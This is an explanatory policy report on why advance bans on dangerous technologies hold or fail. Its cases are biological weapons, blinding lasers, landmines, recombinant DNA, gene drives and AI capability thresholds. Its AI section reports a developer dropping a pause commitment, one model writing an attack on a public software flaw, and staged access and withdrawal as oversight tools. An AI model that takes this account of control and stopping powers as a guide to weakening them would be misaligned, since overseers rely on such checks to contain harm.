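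Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes a Soviet biological weapons programme with five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Western governments learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to calling it defensive. The Soviet documents are still secret, so Zilinskas, who researched the programme, had to rely largely on civilian scientists who lacked the clearance to know how the leaders made their decisions.

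### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Before the defections, some of the best evidence outsiders had came from the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. In 1980, after newspapers reported an outbreak, American analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. These fitted an accident but did not prove one. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to defend the official story that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Several scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

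Meselson later helped to disprove it. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) interviewed families, read gravestones and used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate relatives. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April 1979. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April but seldom did again that month. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on 2 April.

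The map showed where the anthrax came from and when it escaped, but not whether the laboratory was breaking the Convention. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine, which the Convention allows. Although the leak killed people in a city of 1.2 million, establishing a violation required information from defectors and a change of government.

### Verification talks in 2026

Members of the Convention began negotiating a binding agreement on verification in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists verification among seven subjects on which the group must report to a conference in 2027.

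By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates how close the talks are to verification. The August agreement on verification was mostly a list of matters to discuss later, and delegates still disagreed on whether any arrangement could be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block the report. Russia and Iran had both objected to parts of it in recent sessions.

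The group's last session opened on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Even if the delegates adopt the report, inspections will probably remain years away.

CBW Events nevertheless gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but armies might have had little interest in these weapons anyway. The American decision to renounce them in 1969, three years before the Convention was signed, suggests this.

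### Blinding lasers

A 1995 protocol banning laser weapons that cause permanent blindness is the best example of an advance ban that states appear to have kept. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, when many governments still considered such weapons science fiction. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two such weapons for sale. The United States cancelled its programme that year, and in October governments added the protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they later discussed autonomous weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties to the protocol in July 2024.

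*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, stated that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in war. Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, and the advertisements make its claim about production doubtful. Although nobody inspects compliance, the claim about use is more credible because an army could hardly hide that many of its soldiers had suddenly gone blind.

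The protocol may have succeeded because armies gave up little. According to an article in Lawfare, lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which American forces used in Iraq, can often do the same job as blinding lasers. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, also considers blinding lasers to be of limited military value. A writer on the blog Duck of Minerva disagrees, arguing that they had considerable value and that many countries had invested in them.

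The protocol also defined clearly what it banned. As SIPRI explains, it forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not to produce them, and it exempts accidental blinding by other military lasers. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* finds the same strength in an earlier protocol on weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. That protocol bans a single design feature and does not restrict other fragmentation weapons.

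Public revulsion probably helped too. The Red Cross campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also appealed to self-interest, warning that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so the armies that developed it would soon face it themselves.

The history of aerial bombing suggests that revulsion is not enough to sustain a ban. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year moratorium on dropping bombs from balloons, which was then too inaccurate to be of much use. Many people also found aerial bombing abhorrent, and still did in 1907, but by then France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. In 1911 an aeroplane bombed an enemy for the first time. The laser protocol has not yet been tested by a similar rise in the usefulness of the weapon it bans.

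### Landmines

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines was harder to carry out, because armies had already laid millions of them. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Campaigners' yearly surveys recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of this drop, since some wars had ended and clearance teams had removed many mines. By 2024 the count had risen to about 17 a day, largely because of newer wars and improvised mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

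In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily in Ukraine, and they argued that the treaty put them at a disadvantage. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

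The withdrawals show that a ban can last for decades and still fail when members feel threatened. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, but it could still make or buy more. The five governments left openly and gave other countries the six months' notice that the treaty requires, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and gave no such warning.

### Why countries rarely accept inspections

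Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often refuse them. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own country to attack or outmatch the one they are inspecting. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would deter cheating without endangering the inspected country.

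Suppose that a country would gain 20 from cheating undetected and lose 10 if another country caught it. It benefits on average from cheating if the chance of detection is below two thirds. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal where its air defences are weak, the country will refuse them. If it allows only inspections that catch half of all violations, its rival will not trust the agreement.

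Iraq faced this problem after the Gulf War of 1991. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and could in principle have proved this by letting inspectors go anywhere. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so questioning its staff could have revealed how to reach him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

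Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the war would not have happened. That assumes the United States mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes. If it also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

Countries can sometimes check from outside whether others are keeping an agreement. In the 1920s the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because airliners could be turned into bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

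Better inspection methods can also help bans hold. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors should be able to visit almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, with inspections designed to expose less. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without learning the designs of the others. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

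Biological weapons are especially hard to inspect for. A vaccine laboratory may hold the same microbes as a weapons laboratory, and inspectors might learn commercial secrets or discover which diseases an army cannot protect its soldiers against. Vaynman and Volpe place these weapons in their "dead zone" for similar reasons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it could accept a ban without verification. This meant the Soviet Union could join and cheat with little risk of being caught.

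In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything and the other side could respond as soon as a violation began. This is less reassuring for a self-propagating technology, since noticing the release immediately might not be enough to stop it, and inspectors would have to catch the preparations.

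### When bans held

Only some of these bans came before use, but together they suggest what makes a ban last.

| Ban | Value to those giving it up | Could others notice a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low, then rising | Yes | Lapsed when aircraft improved |
| Large warships, 1922 | High | Yes, during construction | Mostly kept until the mid-1930s |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, higher for Soviet leaders | Hardly | The Soviet Union cheated |
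| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Moderate | Yes, with inspectors | Missiles destroyed, treaty ended in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Probably low | Yes, if armies used them | Apparently kept |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Low for most members, later high for some | Usually | Mostly kept, but five states left |

States most reliably kept bans made in advance when they expected to give up little and that expectation did not change. A clear line around what was banned also helped, because armies could keep the related equipment they wanted. When a weapon was valuable, keeping the ban depended much more on other states' ability to detect cheating. A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to keep on all three counts, since armies value them and inspectors could not easily recognise them. A ban on mirror bacteria would be much easier to keep because states would give up little, though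 a hidden laboratory would be as hard to find as the Soviet ones were.

### Does self-propagation help a ban?

A self-spreading weapon may harm the country that releases it, which makes it less useful. This should make a ban easier to keep, but Soviet history suggests that the danger is a weak deterrent. In 1937 the deputy director of the army's biological institute unknowingly caught plague during a vaccine experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. Zilinskas reports that officials responded by moving the institute to an island, and the Soviet programme eventually developed plague as a weapon. A government may also believe that it can vaccinate its own people first.

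The danger to the user also does not prevent accidents. A country that secretly owned blinding lasers would harm nobody until it used them, so the laser protocol can succeed even if a few are kept in storage. A contagious pathogen could escape from a secret laboratory even if the government never intends to use it. A ban on such a pathogen therefore has to stop the work itself, which is much easier to hide than an attack.

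Self-propagation also makes each violation more serious. A country that secretly keeps 100 banned drones leaves the world with 100 more than the ban allows, but a single self-spreading organism released in one country may reach every other. Sometimes people want a technology because it spreads, as with a gene drive against malaria, so the prospect of it reaching their own country would not deter them.

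### Fifty actors over ten years

Suppose 50 laboratories or governments can each release something that nobody could recall, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so every year. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one release is about 99%.

| Actors and yearly chance for each | At least one release in ten years | Average number of releases |
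|---|---|---|
| 50 actors, 1% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 50 actors, 0.5% | 91.8% | 2.5 |
| 50 actors, 0.02% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 violator, 1% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 violator, 5% | 40.1% | 0.5 |

A ban that halved the yearly risk would still leave a 92% chance of at least one release within ten years. The average wait for the first release would rise from about two and a half years to four and a half. If a single release would be an irreversible catastrophe, the delay would help only if people used it to prepare a defence. The ban would have to cut the yearly risk by about 98% to bring the ten-year risk below 10%.

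Halving each actor's yearly chance of a release helps more if each release does limited damage, because it then halves the expected damage. It also helps more when that chance is already small. If the chance were 0.01%, halving it would reduce the ten-year risk from 4.9% to 2.5%.

The table also shows that a single violator will not necessarily cause a disaster, even though a single release may be enough to cause one. If 49 of the 50 actors obeyed the ban completely and the last kept its 1% yearly risk, the ten-year risk would fall from 99% to less than 10%. If secrecy made the violator careless and raised its yearly risk to 5%, the ten-year risk would be 40%.

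The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the actors are independent. But laboratories copy one another's methods, governments react to their rivals, and an accident in one place might frighten the others into stopping. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that a kind of research cannot cause a release at all, and a one-in-ten chance that it carries a 10% yearly risk for each actor. The average risk per actor is still 1% a year, and the expected number of releases is still five. But the chance of at least one release in ten years is only about 10%, because the actors are either all safe or all dangerous.

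The 1% figure is also only an illustration. At that rate, 50 actors would cause about 25 releases in half a century. The 1977 influenza is the only worldwide outbreak since the mid-1970s that most specialists trace to a laboratory or vaccine trial. COVID-19 would be a second if it came from a laboratory. The true rate for pathogens that spread worldwide has probably been much lower than 1%, though it could rise as more people gain the necessary skills.

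Who obeys a ban matters as much as how many do. Suppose that 25 of the 50 actors are careful, with a yearly risk of 0.2% each, and the other 25 are careless, with a yearly risk of 1.8% each. The combined ten-year risk would fall to about 39% if only the careless actors stopped, but would still be about 99% if only the careful ones did.

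## What options lie between a ban and later correction?

A government can allow a technology under conditions that keep later correction possible. These conditions can limit where people use it or how far it can spread, or specify what must happen before they move to the next stage.

### From a pause to graded rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could spread among people. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists to put off the most dangerous experiments. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, the letter also asked for an advisory committee at NIH and an international meeting.

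At the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
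| Low | New organisms, unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Gloves, inward airflow, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Severe harm is possible | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, hosts proven unable to grow outside |

Some experiments stayed off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

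The pause produced little evidence. After seven months, scientists still knew almost nothing about how laboratory bacteria would survive in the wild. They used the time mainly to agree on rules and plan safer bacteria. Most of the evidence came later, from contained experiments. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded. Under one standard, no more than one in 100 million host bacteria could maintain the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. NIH scientists later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus did. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

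Critics think this history is too favourable to the scientists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an "elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Many of the scientists wanted to do the research themselves, and the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. People outside the group had to demand a role in the decisions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to review them.

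The result is also weak evidence that the rules worked, because the danger turned out to be small and looser rules might have led to an equally good outcome. The pause was unusually easy to keep, too, because few laboratories could do the experiments and many of them depended on public money.

### Limits built into a gene drive

The weakened bacteria were safer because they could hardly live outside a laboratory. A gene drive has to spread in the wild to be useful, so its designers have tried to limit how long or how far it spreads.

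In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) proposed splitting a drive into a chain of separate elements. In a chain of three, element C raises the inheritance of B, B raises the inheritance of A, and A carries the desired trait. Nothing drives C, so a carrier with one copy passes it to only half its offspring. Descendants without C stop driving B, and descendants without B stop driving A. Esvelt and Gemmell compare the elements to fuel that runs out.

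Suppose one animal with two copies of each element joins a large wild population, every animal leaves two offspring, the copying never fails and the elements do no harm. After t generations, the expected number of animals carrying A is t² − t + 2, while the number carrying a self-propagating drive doubles every generation.

| Generation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
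| Three-element daisy chain | 2 | 22 | 92 | 382 |
| Self-propagating drive | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

By generation 20, each carrier in the daisy chain produces only about 1.1 new carriers. If the trait reduced its carriers' offspring by a tenth, R would be just below 1.

After a larger release, the trait can still spread to some neighbouring populations. Noble and colleagues modelled five populations in a row, with neighbours exchanging 1% of their animals each generation. When modified animals made up 15% of the first population, a three-element chain spread to nearly all of it. The trait reached about 80% of the second population and 20% of the third, and hardly appeared in the last two. A self-propagating drive spread through all five.

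Other models disagree about how well daisy chains stay local. In *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives*, Dhole, Vella and colleagues (2018) found that a simple chain was practically unable to stay local if the trait reduced carriers' fitness by up to 30%, even when only 0.5% of animals migrated each generation. In *Daisy-chain gene drives* (Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, the trait peaked at about 11% in the neighbouring population, compared with about 99% for a self-propagating drive. One likely reason is that Verkuijl and colleagues assumed that each driving element slightly harmed its carriers and that extra wild animals kept arriving in the neighbouring population, while the main analysis by Dhole and colleagues assumed neither. A regulator would therefore need measurements of fitness and migration at the release site before trusting either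 forecast.

Another kind of drive dies out unless people release enough of it. In one design, modified animals carry two genetic constructs, each of which makes a toxin and blocks the other's. An animal that inherits only one construct dies. While carriers are rare, they mate mostly with wild animals, and their young die. For a trait that reduces fitness by 10%, Dhole and colleagues calculated that modified animals would have to exceed 72% of the population for the drive to persist. In their simulations, this drive never established itself in a neighboring population.

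A high threshold also makes reversal easier. Establishing the drive among 10,000 wild insects would take about 25,700 modified ones. If the drive later took over an isolated population of 10,000, adding about 3,900 wild insects would bring the drive back below the threshold, and it would decline.

However, a drive too weak to escape may also be too weak to persist where it is released. Xu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, simulated newer designs with thresholds of 4.6%, 18% and 61%. The 61% design retreated wherever it met wild animals on even ground. The 4.6% design could invade from a port if as few as five carriers arrived every generation, although a single shipment of 100 failed. Regular shipping could therefore spread a drive whose threshold would stop a single accidental release. Thresholds are also lower in species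 that care for a few young, because when some of the young die, their surviving siblings, which usually carry the drive, get more food.

*Modelling daisy quorum drive* (De Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive that begins as a daisy chain and later acquires a threshold. A small release could start it, and it might still stay local.

A mutation could remove a daisy chain's limit. If part of one element moved into another further along, the chain could close into what Noble and colleagues call a "necklace", which would spread like a self-propagating drive. They found ways to make the elements less alike, which should make necklaces rarer, but said that researchers still had to test the chains' stability in large animal populations. Even a very rare mutation becomes likely in a big enough population. If one carrier in 10 million formed a necklace, a release that reached 50 million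 mosquitoes would produce about five necklaces.

### Trials with stopping points

Researchers can also limit a release by starting small and deciding at each stage whether to continue. The US National Academies' *Phased Testing and Scientific Approaches to Reducing Potential Harms of Gene Drives*, a chapter of their 2016 report, adapts the World Health Organization's pathway for modified mosquitoes. Researchers begin in laboratories and small cages, then move to large outdoor cages or isolated sites such as islands. They then carry out open releases of increasing size, followed by long-term monitoring.

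Researchers decide before they start what results would justify continuing. The chapter's hypothetical example requires the drive to reach more than 95% of the target species and interbreeding with related species to stay below 1% over ten generations. Setting these figures early makes it harder for an enthusiastic team to excuse a poor result. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (second edition, 2021) also describes independent monitoring boards that can recommend stopping a trial early.

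Gregory Kaebnick, who served on the National Academies' committee, and his colleagues defended this approach in *Science* in 2016. They opposed a moratorium on all gene drive research and wanted precautions aimed at specific concerns, such as unwanted effects on an ecosystem. The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies* quotes their image of a road with "flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps".

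But a drive without a threshold may be impossible to stop once it leaves the cage. Noble and colleagues point out that if a self-propagating drive succeeded in a field trial, it would by definition go on to cross borders. The National Academies' chapter concedes that gene drive organisms will probably persist in nature. Holding trials on islands reduces the risk but does not remove it. Australia's rabbit virus, for example, escaped from an island trial. The weak drive described earlier dies out 69% of the time when it starts from a single animal. If one carrier a year reached the mainland from an island trial of that drive, the chance that at least one line would take hold over five years would be about 84%.

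Experts on malaria mosquitoes have proposed making the main decision earlier. James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, recommend a major safety review at the end of laboratory testing, before any mosquito enters the field. Regulators already take a similar approach to insects imported for pest control, because those insects may also establish themselves permanently.

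Noble and colleagues suggest testing a daisy-chain version first, since it could have the same effect on local mosquitoes as the self-propagating version. The test would help show whether the altered mosquitoes transmit less malaria and whether they harm other species, but it could not show how far the self-propagating version would travel, which neighbouring countries would most want to know.

### Capability thresholds for AI

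AI developers have tried to set stopping points by capability instead of place. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Under the policy, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

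A threshold of this kind resembles the levels agreed at Asilomar, because greater risk requires stricter precautions. It also lets a company decide what to do before it has a valuable model waiting for release. But the company can later change its promise. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause because competitors were not waiting. People still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. One commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong thought it would be strange to read an earlier pledge to delay as applying only if rivals delayed too.

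Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for risk reports and outside reviews and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The reports and reviews can reveal a danger, but somebody still has to decide to stop.

### One model with two levels of access

Under staged access, a developer keeps the weights and limits who can use a capability. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had done the same with its previous model in June. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported that the June version of Fable passed requests on some topics to a weaker model. Its safeguards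 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

The case for restricting the stronger version is that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. They need that time because models can write attacks quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities for vetted users.

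Suppose defenders with early access repair a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month. After five months, roughly the time a Chinese open-weight model took to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, about 33% of the flaws would remain. If a rival caught up in two months, 64% would remain. Staged access therefore helps most when the developer is well ahead and defenders act quickly. It also leaves the developer able to withdraw its own model, but not a rival's.

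### When competitors do not wait

The scientists who paused in 1974 also had rivals, but there were few of them and they agreed to stop together, which AI companies have not done. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that paused might lose its lead without making the world any safer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of their company's employees. Such evaluators can find a problem and warn about it, but they cannot halt a release.

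Legislation can make competitors follow the same rules, though it can't bind developers beyond its reach. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Voluntary thresholds therefore have some value even if companies later weaken them, because lawmakers can copy a rule that a company has shown to be workable.

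### Stopping before the spread exceeds the response

Any of these arrangements can fail if the stopping point comes when there are already more copies than people can remove.

Suppose responders can remove up to 10,000 copies but take 60 days to act. If copies double every ten days, they multiply 64-fold in that time, so a trial could start with up to 156. If copies double every day, even a single copy grows to more than 10,000 within two weeks, so the last useful chance to stop the spread is before release. A regulator could use this calculation to set the size of each stage in a trial, with a wide margin for spread that nobody notices.

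The response time also has to be realistic. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested that power for a hosted model. Researchers could test the removal of a high-threshold gene drive by establishing it on an isolated island and then adding enough wild insects to make it die out. They could not safely test the removal of a self-propagating drive outdoors, because a failed test would leave the drive spreading in the wild.
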